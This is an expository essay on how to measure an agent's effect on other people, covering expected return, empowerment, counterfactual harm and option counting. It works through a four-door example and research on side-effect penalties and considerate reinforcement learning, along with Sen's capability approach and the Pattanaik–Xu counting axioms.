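# Measuring how an agent's actions affect others: expected return, options, empowerment and counterfactual harm

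## What has to be decided before an effect on others can be measured

An agent's actions can make other people better or worse off, and can widen or narrow what those people are able to do. AI safety researchers, and economists and philosophers before them, have proposed several formal measures of these effects. One is the change in the other person's expected return, the average total reward they will collect from now on. Others are the change in their options, in their control over what happens next (empowerment), or in the range of goals they could reach. Counterfactual harm is how much worse off someone ends up than they would otherwise have been. Locking a stranger in a cellar scores badly on all these measures, but in harder cases they can rank the same actions in opposite orders, as a small invented example can show.

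### Four doors

Ann may open one of four doors. The room behind door A is worth 6 to her, the room behind B is worth 5, and the rooms behind C and D are worth nothing. She knows these figures and opens whichever door has the highest average worth. Before she chooses, a robot does one of four things:

- *Leave alone*: it changes nothing.
- *Funnel*: it closes B, C and D, and raises the worth of A to 10.
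- *Clutter*: it removes A and adds four new rooms, each worth 0.
- *Gamble*: it makes A worth either 12 or 0 with equal chance, and Ann cannot see which before she chooses.

The robot is the acting agent, the person or machine whose action is being assessed. Ann is the affected agent, someone else whose wellbeing or agency the action may change. The figures compare each action with doing nothing.

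| Robot's action | Change in Ann's expected return | Change in Ann's empowerment | Expected counterfactual harm to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Funnel | +4 | −2 bits | 0 |
| Clutter | −1 | +0.81 bits | 1 |
| Gamble | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first measure is expected return. If the robot leaves things alone, Ann opens door A and gets 6. After the funnel she gets 10, a gain of 4. After the clutter the best door left is B, so she gets 5, a loss of 1. After the gamble, door A is still worth 6 on average, which is more than B, so she opens it and her expected return doesn't change.

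Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that Ann's choice of door could carry about the room she ends up in. When every door leads to its own room, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of doors. Four doors give 2 bits and a single door gives none, so the funnel reduces her empowerment by 2 bits. The clutter leaves three old doors and four new ones, which raises her empowerment to log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The gamble leaves four doors leading to four rooms, so her empowerment stays at 2 bits, because it doesn't depend on what the rooms are worth.

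Counterfactual harm counts only the cases in which Ann ends up worse off. The funnel never makes her worse off, so its harm is 0. The clutter always leaves her 1 worse off, so its harm is 1. The gamble leaves her with an empty room half the time, when she would otherwise have had 6. The other half of the time she gains 6, which doesn't count, so the gamble's average harm is half of 6, or 3.

So a robot built to raise Ann's expected return would funnel her, and one built to raise her empowerment would add worthless rooms to her corridor. The gamble scores the same as doing nothing in two columns and is the worst action in the third. These results are quite sensitive to the set-up. If Ann could see what was behind A before choosing, she would take the 12 when it was there and choose B when it was not. Her average would then rise from 6 to 8.5, and the expected harm would fall from 3 to 0.5.

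### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A state describes the world at one moment. In the corridor, it records which doors are open and what lies behind them. An action is a move available in a state, such as opening door B. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state, such as "open the best door". It can include randomness, as in "open a door at random".

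The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give the standard definition of the value function, the rule that assigns an expected return to each state under a stated policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

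Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t+k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 delayed by two steps counts as 8.1. Ann's corridor has only one step, so discounting has no effect, and the value of the untouched corridor under her best-door policy is 6.

The superscript $\pi$ matters because the size of the effect depends on Ann's policy. If she opened doors at random, the untouched corridor would be worth 2.75 to her, the average of 6, 5, 0 and 0, and the clutter would reduce that to 5/7, about 0.71. The same act by the robot lowers expected return by 1 for a careful Ann and by about 2 for a careless Ann. Measuring an effect on her expected return therefore requires assumptions about how she behaves as well as what she likes.

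### Information in bits

Mutual information is the amount that learning one quantity tells an observer about another. For an action $X$ and a resulting state $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose Ann picks one of the four original doors at random, with equal probability. Each matching pair of door and room has probability 1/4, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/16. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. The sum of these logarithms, weighted by the probability of each pair, is the mutual information, which is 2 bits. An observer who sees which room she is in can work out which door she took. If Ann always opens A, the observer learns nothing from seeing her there, and the mutual information is zero.

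Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways Ann might act, so her habit of taking A does not lower it. Some researchers instead use the information her actions carry under the policy she actually follows. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this version effective empowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. If Ann always takes the best door, her effective empowerment is zero in every row of the table.

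Empowerment, measured in bits, depends on how many outcomes an observer could tell apart, regardless of their value. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. Someone who can choose whether to press it gets at most one bit of empowerment from it.

### What would have happened

Claims about what would have happened to Ann also need a structural causal model, which is a set of equations and chance variables. Each equation fixes one quantity from others, and the chance variables represent everything left to luck. For the gamble, let a fair coin $U$ decide what is behind A. Let $R$ be the robot's action and $D$ the door Ann opens, which depends on $R$. Her payoff is then $Y = f(R, D, U)$. Suppose the coin lands tails and she finds nothing. To work out what she would have had otherwise, we keep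 the coin at tails, set $R$ to "leave alone", and run the equations again. In that case she opens A and gets 6, so on this occasion the robot's gamble left her 6 worse off.

Probabilities alone do not always settle such a question. Suppose A was already a fair lottery between 12 and 0 before the robot arrived, and the robot's action leaves the odds unchanged. If the same coin decides the prize whether or not the robot acts, Ann is never worse off and the harm is zero. If the robot's action brings in a new coin, it turns a 12 into a 0 a quarter of the time, and the expected harm is 3. Ann's odds with and without the robot are the same in both cases. Only the equations differ, and in real cases somebody has to justify them. That is one reason some writers prefer to compare average outcomes and make no claim about the individual.

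### Wellbeing and agency

The funnel leaves Ann richer and without a choice. To describe that as a mixed result, one has to separate her wellbeing (how well things go for her) from her agency (what she is able to bring about). The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar distinction. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) considers a person who fights successfully for a cause at great personal sacrifice, perhaps of their life. This person has achieved a great deal as an agent, but has no matching achievement in wellbeing. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, lectures delivered in 1984, Sen treats the two as separate perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other.

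We can also distinguish what people achieve from what they are free to achieve. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, sets out the four combinations that this distinction and the previous one produce, and discusses cases that bear directly on the corridor. In one, a voter on her way to vote for a candidate meets armed supporters of that candidate, who force her to vote as she already intended. Her agency is violated even though she gets the vote she wanted. The funnel is somewhat similar, since Ann was going to open A anyway and the robot closed only doors she would have passed by. Someone who thinks Ann has lost nothing must explain why the voter has lost something. One answer is that the voter was wronged by the threat, and the robot threatened nobody. But Keleher also describes a woman with a nice house and plenty to eat who may not choose her own clothes or invite guests. She has access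 to resources without control over them, and that description doesn't depend on anyone threatening her with force.

Keleher is free to use the postal service and does not want to decide which truck or airport should carry each letter. Someone who had to make all those decisions would have more options but probably less of what they value. Four extra rooms worth nothing seem to be options of this kind, since they raise Ann's empowerment by 0.81 bits but it is hard to see what she could do with them.

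The line between wellbeing and agency is disputed. In the capability approach, which Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum helped to develop, a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, and a functioning is a capability that the person has realised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. She lacks the capability to vote. Someone who lives near the station but stays at home on election day has the capability without the functioning. On this approach, people's wellbeing already depends on what they are able to do and be, so removing an option can lower it even if the person would never have used that option.

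Expected return can measure either a person's wellbeing or her success as an agent, depending on what the reward covers. If Ann's reward covers only her own comfort, her expected return tracks her wellbeing. If it covers every cause she cares about, including ones for which she would give up comfort, it tracks her success as an agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues write of the "wellbeing and agency" of others and use one value function for both in their main formulas. This is convenient, but a reader cannot tell from the final number which of the two has changed.

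### From vases to people

The question entered AI safety through an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot has to move a box across a room. A vase stands in its path, the reward doesn't account for vases, and the robot knocks it over. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many things to list them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising "change to the environment" in general, but such a penalty needs a baseline to measure change against. If the robot is penalised for every departure from the initial state, it has a reason to resist all change, including changes made by other people. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the designer has to define what doing nothing means for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

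Later in the same discussion they remark that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." For several years most of the technical work addressed side effects rather than harm to others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalised a machine for making states of the world harder for the machine itself to reach. *Reframing Impact*, a series of essays that Alex Turner began publishing in 2019 under the pen name TurnTrout, started instead from the question of why some things seem like a big deal to us, and included an essay titled "World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact". *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposed rewarding an agent for preserving the ability to perform future tasks. *Avoiding Negative Side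 Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied what a single agent does to its environment, and listed settings with several agents among the open questions.

The future-task method scored future tasks by how well the machine itself could do them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replaced the machine's value functions with those of the people who come after it. In one of their simulated kitchens, a tall agent that plans only for its own next visit may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent needs longer to fetch it.

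Yang and colleagues consider bystanders, who are affected by an agent that is not trying to help them. They also argue that reachability is too coarse a measure of what bystanders can lose. Suppose the robot rewired the corridor so that whichever door Ann opened, she entered one of the four rooms at random. She could still reach every room, but her choice of door would no longer affect which one she entered, so her empowerment would fall from 2 bits to zero.

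### The three choices behind every figure

Krakovna and colleagues noticed that a penalty for side effects has separable parts, and that different faults come from different parts. They split it into a baseline, the state with which the actual state is compared, and a measure of deviation from that baseline. Many deviation measures then fit a single template:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

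The actual state is $s_t$ and the baseline state is $s'_t$. Each $x$ is a source of value, $V_x$ scores a state according to that source, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ turns a difference $d$ into a penalty. Setting $f$ to $\max(d, 0)$ penalizes only losses, while $|d|$ penalizes gains as well. In 2018 the scores described what the machine could reach or achieve, but the formula can also measure an effect on Ann if her scores replace the machine's. Whoever uses it this way has to answer three questions.

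One decision is what to measure about the other person. With the baseline unchanged, replacing expected return with empowerment turns the clutter from a loss into a gain. Sen distinguishes identifying the objects of value from saying how valuable each one is. Identification alone gives a partial ranking, in which one option is better than another if it is ahead on some object and behind on none. Applying that rule to all three columns of the table, with less harm counted as better, shows that leaving alone is better than the gamble but doesn't settle the other five comparisons. Those need weights, which no amount of information about the corridor will provide.

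Another decision is what to compare the robot's effect with. The table uses the corridor as it would be if the robot did nothing. Yang and colleagues mention comparing with an assistant that acts uniformly at random. A robot that chose among its four actions this way would leave Ann with 6.75 on average, so by that comparison a robot that touches nothing leaves her with 0.75 less.

Finally, the robot's designer has to decide how to combine the differences across possible outcomes and across people. The order of operations matters. Under the gamble, Ann gains 6 or loses 6 with equal probability. If the designer averages first and then keeps only losses, the result is 0. If the designer keeps only losses in each case and then averages, the result is 3, even though the measured quantity and the baseline are the same.

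The same choice arises when an action affects several people, where it is a more familiar moral question. Suppose Ann gains 4 from the funnel and a second person, Ben, loses 3. Adding the two gives a gain of 1, while a rule that ignores gains records a loss of 3. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer an average over possible value functions, the worst case among them, and a version that gives no credit for improvements. They use the same formula whether the value functions represent many people or many guesses about one person. This keeps the mathematics simple but hides a moral assumption, since a designer may well want to treat a one-in-two risk that Ann loses 6 differently from the certainty that one of two people loses 6. Adding Ann's gain to Ben's loss also assumes that a unit of reward means the same for both of them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this among the limitations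 of their method, since different agents may gain rewards on very different scales and the right correction may be hard to determine.

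## The change in others' expected return

Expected return is the measure in the corridor example that stays closest to what Ann herself wants. The case for relying on it starts from a view that the economist John Harsanyi called preference autonomy. The handbook chapter *Desire-fulfillment theory* quotes him as saying that, in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". If Harsanyi is right, moving a vase or shutting a door matters only if it makes somebody's life go better or worse by that person's own standards. An agent then has no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, or one that makes no difference to what anyone wants.

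This view also explains why penalising change in general often works. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. People mostly keep their rooms the way they like them. When they don't, a robot that leaves everything alone misses a chance to help, and a measure based on their expected return reflects that. The measure also reflects the size of an effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points out that a robot rewarded only for being able to undo its actions loses the same amount for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire, but the fire would lower the expected return of the people who cook there far more. Options also count to the extent that they are useful. For example, losing the only key to a workshop lowers the expected return of everyone who needed to work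 in it.

### A reward that includes other people

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues turned this idea into a reward for a machine that learns by reinforcement, which means trying actions and coming to prefer those that bring in more reward. One acting agent learns a task, and other agents use the same space after it has finished. A state is terminal if the acting agent can never leave it and can gain no further reward there. Until it reaches such a state, the acting agent receives only the reward for its own task. On the final step it also receives a term for everyone else:

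$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, $r_1$ is the acting agent's own reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are "caring coefficients". With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ the agent ignores everyone else, and with $\alpha_1 = 0$ it ignores its own task.

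The machine will rarely know exactly what others want. The designer therefore supplies a set $\mathcal{V}$ of candidate value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. The function $F$ reduces them to one number, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider three ways of doing so:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{expected:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s') \\ \text{worst case:}\quad & \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s') \\ \text{losses only:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{V} P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big) \end{aligned}$$

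The expected version rewards the machine for helping people as well as for not harming them. The worst-case version uses the candidate that gives the final state the lowest value, however improbable that candidate is. The losses-only version caps each value at its level in the initial state $s_0$, so the machine loses reward for making things worse and gains nothing for improving them. In a 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted that even with this version, the best policy might cause bad side effects while doing "just enough good to counterbalance them". For example, a robot that broke Ann's mug and left her money of equal worth would lose no reward.

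A further version gives each agent $i$ a separate weight, and replaces the final-step term with

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

The inner sum averages over guesses about what one agent wants, and the outer sum adds the results across agents. This lets a designer represent uncertainty about one agent without treating each guess as a separate agent. The designer also has to choose how much weight each agent gets. In one experiment, an agent's weight determines whether the machine goes through that agent's garden or around it.

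### A doll, a kitchen and a key

The experiments, published in 2022, took place in small grid worlds. In one, six agents want to play with the same doll. Each comes in by its own entrance, plays, and leaves the same way, with a penalty of 1 per step. The first agent learns what to do with the doll when it finishes. With no added term, it takes the doll with it. With the expected version, it puts the doll as close as possible to the majority. With the worst-case version, it chooses the spot that minimises the distance for the farthest agent. With the losses-only version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make the sixth agent worse off.

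A simpler case on a straight line gives the same three answers. Suppose four people stand at 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres, the doll lies at 8 metres, and each person's value is minus the distance they have to walk to it. The average walk is shortest, at 2.75 metres, when the doll is between 1 and 2 metres. The longest walk is shortest when the doll is at 5 metres. Under the losses-only version the doll stays at 8 metres, since moving it in either direction lengthens somebody's walk and the machine gets no credit for the walks it shortens. The average walk is then 5.75 metres, because the first three people walk much farther than they would if the doll were between 1 and 2 metres, while the fourth walks only 2 metres.

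In the kitchen experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested whether it matters whose value function the machine uses. They compared the expected version with a machine that had no added term and with one that planned as if it would do the next agent's task itself. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the acting agent's extra steps and the second is the next agent's. An infinity sign means the next agent could not finish.

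| What the added term values | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| The acting agent's own future return | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's future return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the acting agent has to close the fridge or the remaining ingredients will spoil. Both agents have the same abilities, so imagining itself as the next user works. In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for a cook without allergies, but an allergic cook needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. A machine that imagines itself as the next cook only cleans, because it has no allergies, so the allergic cook who comes next can't use the kitchen. In Salt, the tall machine's use of the top shelf means the shorter agent needs one extra step. In Cookies, the machine turns on an oven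 it has no use for, which takes one step and saves the next agent two.

In these comparisons, the acting agent knew the next agent's true value function with certainty. The results therefore show how much that knowledge helps, but not how a machine would get it.

Another experiment, Craft-World, varied the weight $\alpha_2$ that the acting agent gave to others. Two agents, one after the other, must collect materials and make a box in a factory. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make anything. With a small positive weight, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which lowers its own reward little or not at all and helps the second agent a great deal. At larger weights, the first agent also carries extra materials to the factory for the second. The second agent gains slightly, the first loses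 a lot, and their average reward falls.

We should expect that fall from the formula. If we ignore discounting, equal weights make the machine maximise the sum of the two returns. With a weight of 10 on the other agent, it would take up to ten extra steps to save the other agent one. Whether this is a fault depends on whose steps matter. A designer may be happy for a robot to go to a lot of trouble for a person, and would then have no reason to care about the average of the two returns.

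### Valuing the machine's own future tasks

The machine that imagined itself as the next cook was a simplified form of the future-task method. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the thought that side effects matter because we may later want the same machine to do something else in the same place. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it later. The added reward in state $s$ is

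$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$ (here $F$ is a distribution over tasks, unlike the $F$ above). $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the machine would need to reach the goal from $s$ by the best route. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal two steps away is worth 0.81 and a goal out of reach is worth 0. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 in a terminal state and $1-\gamma$ elsewhere, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the current task ends at that step.

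In one test, the machine had to push a box out of its way, either permanently into a corner or to one side. Either way, the machine could not return to the starting state. A machine rewarded for being able to return there therefore had no reason to avoid the corner, and pushed the box into it. The future-task machine pushed the box to the side, because some future tasks involve moving it.

The method can make a machine interfere with other people. In a simulated restaurant with a conveyor belt, a diner will eat a dish of sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. Once the diner has eaten it, no future task involving that dish is possible, so the machine takes the dish off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and her co-authors ran an imaginary copy of the machine that had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, and gave credit for a future task only to the extent that the copy could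 do it too. Interference fell from once per episode to zero when the values were calculated exactly, and from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode when a neural network estimated them. A machine that scored states by the diner's expected return would have had no reason to take the sushi, since the diner loses a meal.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that the basic future-task reward, without the imaginary copy, is a special case of their expected version. The two are identical when there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = \beta$, and the candidate value functions are the machine's own for the future tasks, with matching probabilities. Without discounting, a goal two steps away counts the same as one 200 steps away if the machine is sure to reach both.

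### Finding out what others value

In practice nobody hands a robot the value function of the next person to use the kitchen. One approach is for the machine to put itself in the other agent's position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat. The robot learned a function $Q(s,a)$, its own expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then learned a second function that mixed its own prospects with the cat's, using the training target

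$$y^{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s^{\text{emp}}, a')$$

Here $y$ is the ordinary target for the robot's own return, $s^{\text{emp}}$ is the next state with robot and cat swapped, and $\beta$ is now a selfishness weight between 0 and 1. The robot earned 1 for each step it survived, and either the robot or the cat could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time during training. An injured cat left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot.

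This method assumes that a situation is worth as much to the cat as it would be to the robot, the same assumption that failed in the example of the cook with the peanut allergy. Bussmann and colleagues defend the assumption only for some kinds of reward, such as physical harm.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, try to avoid projecting the machine's own task onto others. Their machine invents $N$ reward functions at random and learns a function $Q_i$ for each from its own experience. It then applies these to the other agent's state:

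$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{\text{others}}, a) - Q_i(s^{\text{others}}, \varnothing)\Big)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, so the machine gets credit for any improvement over the result of inaction. A separate penalty covers damage to the surroundings. The test is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In a layout where the rescue required a detour, a machine trained with only its own task reward and the damage penalty never rescued the person in the final 100 training episodes. Adding the empathy term raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent. In a simple layout with an empty vat in the way, the full method left the vat intact 99.2 per cent of the time.

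Random rewards probably work here because being stuck in a vat is bad for almost any goal. The machine can learn this from its own experience, since it also gets stuck if it walks into a vat. Tong and colleagues say their method has an advantage over that of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues because it needs no information about others' rewards. But a machine that has never had an allergic reaction would learn nothing about allergies this way, however many random rewards it generated.

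Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested the assumption of shared values more directly. Each of their agents learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happen to the others. In a game called Escape Room, some agents must give up a reward of 1 to pull a lever so that others can leave and receive 10. Ordinary learners never pull it. Agents that used their own reward models to value others' outcomes reached the best possible total, as did agents that could see the others' true rewards. In another game, agents clean a river so that apples will grow, and an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Agents using their own reward models still cooperated, and shared the returns more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards. However, no method gave more apples to those who valued them more. The agents' values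 also differed only mildly, since they all still liked apples. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work for agents that find altogether different things rewarding.

The alternative is to infer what people want from what they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. In *EMOTE* (2023), the learning agent trains on a weighted sum of its own reward and the reward it infers for the other agent. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) deals with an earlier step, in which the machine must work out which parts of its surroundings are agents.

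Behaviour can mislead. A chef who blocks the cooking pot may not want the meal cooked, or may simply dislike the colleague who is cooking it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving agent $i$ the reward

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself, $n$ is the size of the group, and $\lambda_i$ is the agent's altruism, which is negative if it wants others to do badly. An observer can provably separate $r_i$ from $\lambda_i$ by watching each agent in two sufficiently different groups, provided the agents' behaviour is in a certain kind of equilibrium.

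Villin and Dimitrakakis then simulated a kitchen with three mildly spiteful chefs who worked in pairs. A machine inferred the chefs' goals and replaced one of them, with its altruism set to a chosen level. When the machine learned from all three pairings, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner given the true rewards. The error in the chef's return was 0.025, on a scale where random guessing gives an error of 1. With only one pairing to learn from, the error was 0.330. A rival method, also limited to one pairing, had an error of 0.450, and raising its altruism did not help the chef and sometimes left the chef worse off. They conclude that machines "tuned to 'be kind' may in fact behave adversarially". Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had listed this danger as a limitation of their own approach. A larger caring coefficient does not prevent it, because the machine then pursues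 the wrong value function harder.

### Fixed habits and unfinished tasks

Even a correct value function gives a person's expected return only if they behave in a particular way. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues treat other people as part of the environment and assume their policies don't change, arguing that a robot often can't make people cooperate. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) keeps this assumption and restates the method for AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. One of its examples is a robot chef that should not finish the milk in a shared student kitchen if others may need some later.

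The assumption can change the answer a great deal. Suppose Ann always opens door A out of habit. If the robot removes door A, a model with that fixed habit predicts that she will get nothing, a loss of 6. If she would look for the next best door instead, she loses only 1. A model of someone's old habits can also understate a loss. Someone who finds the oven hot every evening may stop allowing time to heat it, so she loses more than the model predicts on the evening when the robot leaves it off.

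The formula also counts what happens to others only after the acting agent has finished, so a robot could carry the only hammer around all day, return it at the end, and lose no reward. In their 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed a version for agents who act at the same time. It adds a share of the others' expected rewards at every step, so it requires their reward functions instead of their value functions.

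Including the added term only at the end creates another difficulty, because the robot can delay a negative term, or avoid it, by not finishing. Suppose each step gives the robot a reward of −1, both weights are 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next person's expected return is −20 whatever the robot does. The robot's total is −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19 if it finishes on its next step, but −10 if it wanders forever. So it never finishes, even though finishing would not harm the next person.

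Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected version if there is no discounting, the robot's own reward is negative at every step, and some policy is sure to finish from every state. Suppose that an optimal policy might never finish from some state. Its expected total from there would be minus infinity, because the undiscounted negative rewards could continue forever. A policy that is sure to finish has a finite total, so the first policy was not optimal. The conditions are fairly narrow. They exclude discounting, which is standard in this kind of learning, and any robot that gets a positive reward for each step it works. The basic future-task method largely avoids the problem by giving the robot a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the added reward at each step before the end. If the robot waited forever in one state, these rewards would add up to exactly what it would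 get for finishing there.

### The four doors again

Suppose the robot in Ann's corridor uses the expected version, knows what every room is worth to her, and gives her return the same weight as its own. Ignoring discounting, it earns an added reward of 6 for leaving her alone, 5 for the clutter, 6 for the gamble and 10 for the funnel. It would give up almost 4 units of its own reward to carry out the funnel, which closes three of her doors and improves the fourth. It would also gamble with her prize if that saved it a single step, because the gamble earns the same added reward as leaving her alone.

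With the losses-only version, the funnel earns 6, the same as leaving Ann alone, so the robot is now indifferent between closing the doors and leaving them open. The result for the gamble depends on when the coin lands, even though Ann's odds are the same either way. If the coin has landed by the time the robot finishes, the final state is worth 12 or 0. The cap reduces the 12 to 6, so the average is 3. If the coin lands only when Ann opens the door, the final state is worth 6 and the robot loses nothing.

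Someone who defends expected return can reply that the figures leave out any value Ann places on having a choice. If that is worth 5 to her, the untouched corridor is worth 11 and the funnel lowers her return by 1. This is a fair reply, but the robot then has to know how much she minds closed doors, and her past choices among open ones may not reveal it. The same reply is harder to make about the gamble. A person who dislikes risk may value 12 units of money at less than twice 6, but the figures in the corridor already represent how much Ann values the rooms.

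A stronger reply is that the robot should be less certain about what Ann wants. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that room A is worth nothing to her, even after the robot's improvements, while B is still worth 5. Leaving her alone is then worth $6(1-p) + 5p = 6 - p$, and the funnel is worth $10(1-p)$. A robot that maximizes her expected return should leave the doors open when $p > 4/9$, while one that maximizes her worst-case return should leave them open for any $p > 0$. In both cases, Ann's other doors matter to the robot only because it might be wrong about which one she wants.

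## The change in others' options

To act on a person's expected return, a robot has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong about what she wants, and often it can't. In those cases, it is more practical to measure her option set, the outcomes or tasks she could bring about from her current situation. For example, a hotel's cleaning robot has almost no information about tomorrow's guests, but it can check that it has left the lift working and the fire exit clear.

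Options may also matter when we know for certain what a person wants. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate, Jill, whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. Economists usually value a set of options by the best one in it. By that standard, Jill does equally well whether she picks engineering from a broad range of occupations or has no other choice. Anyone who thinks the range matters must give some value to the occupations she turned down. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguished this intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role. His capability approach includes the intrinsic value, since a person's capability set contains the lives she could lead as well as the one she leads.

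Foster also describes a version of Jill who is undecided and may turn out to prefer teaching. She has a reason to keep both occupations open even if she cares only about the one she ends up in. Because Jill herself is unsure, a robot that asked her what she wanted could not rely on her answer.

### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

If options matter in themselves, we need a way to compare how much freedom two option sets offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for such a ranking. Here $A \succsim B$ means that set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as set $B$, $A \succ B$ means that it offers more, and $A \sim B$ means that they offer the same.

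- *Anonymity*: any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, so $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$.
- *Strict monotonicity*: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$.
- *Independence*: if $x$ belongs to neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$.

They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A$ has at least as many options as $B$.

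The proof starts with anonymity, which implies that a person with only room A is as free as a person with only room B. By independence, adding room C to both sets preserves this equality, so $\{A,C\} \sim \{B,C\}$. Swapping one room for another therefore never changes how much freedom a set gives. Since a series of swaps can turn any set into any other of the same size, all sets of the same size give equal freedom. Strict monotonicity implies that two rooms give more freedom than one, and independence extends this to larger sets, so that five rooms give more freedom than four.

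Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result "the naive principle of simply counting". *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objection that counting ranks a menu containing only a rotten apple equally with one containing only a good apple. In Ann's corridor, counting makes the clutter the robot's best action because it leaves her seven rooms, even though six are worthless.

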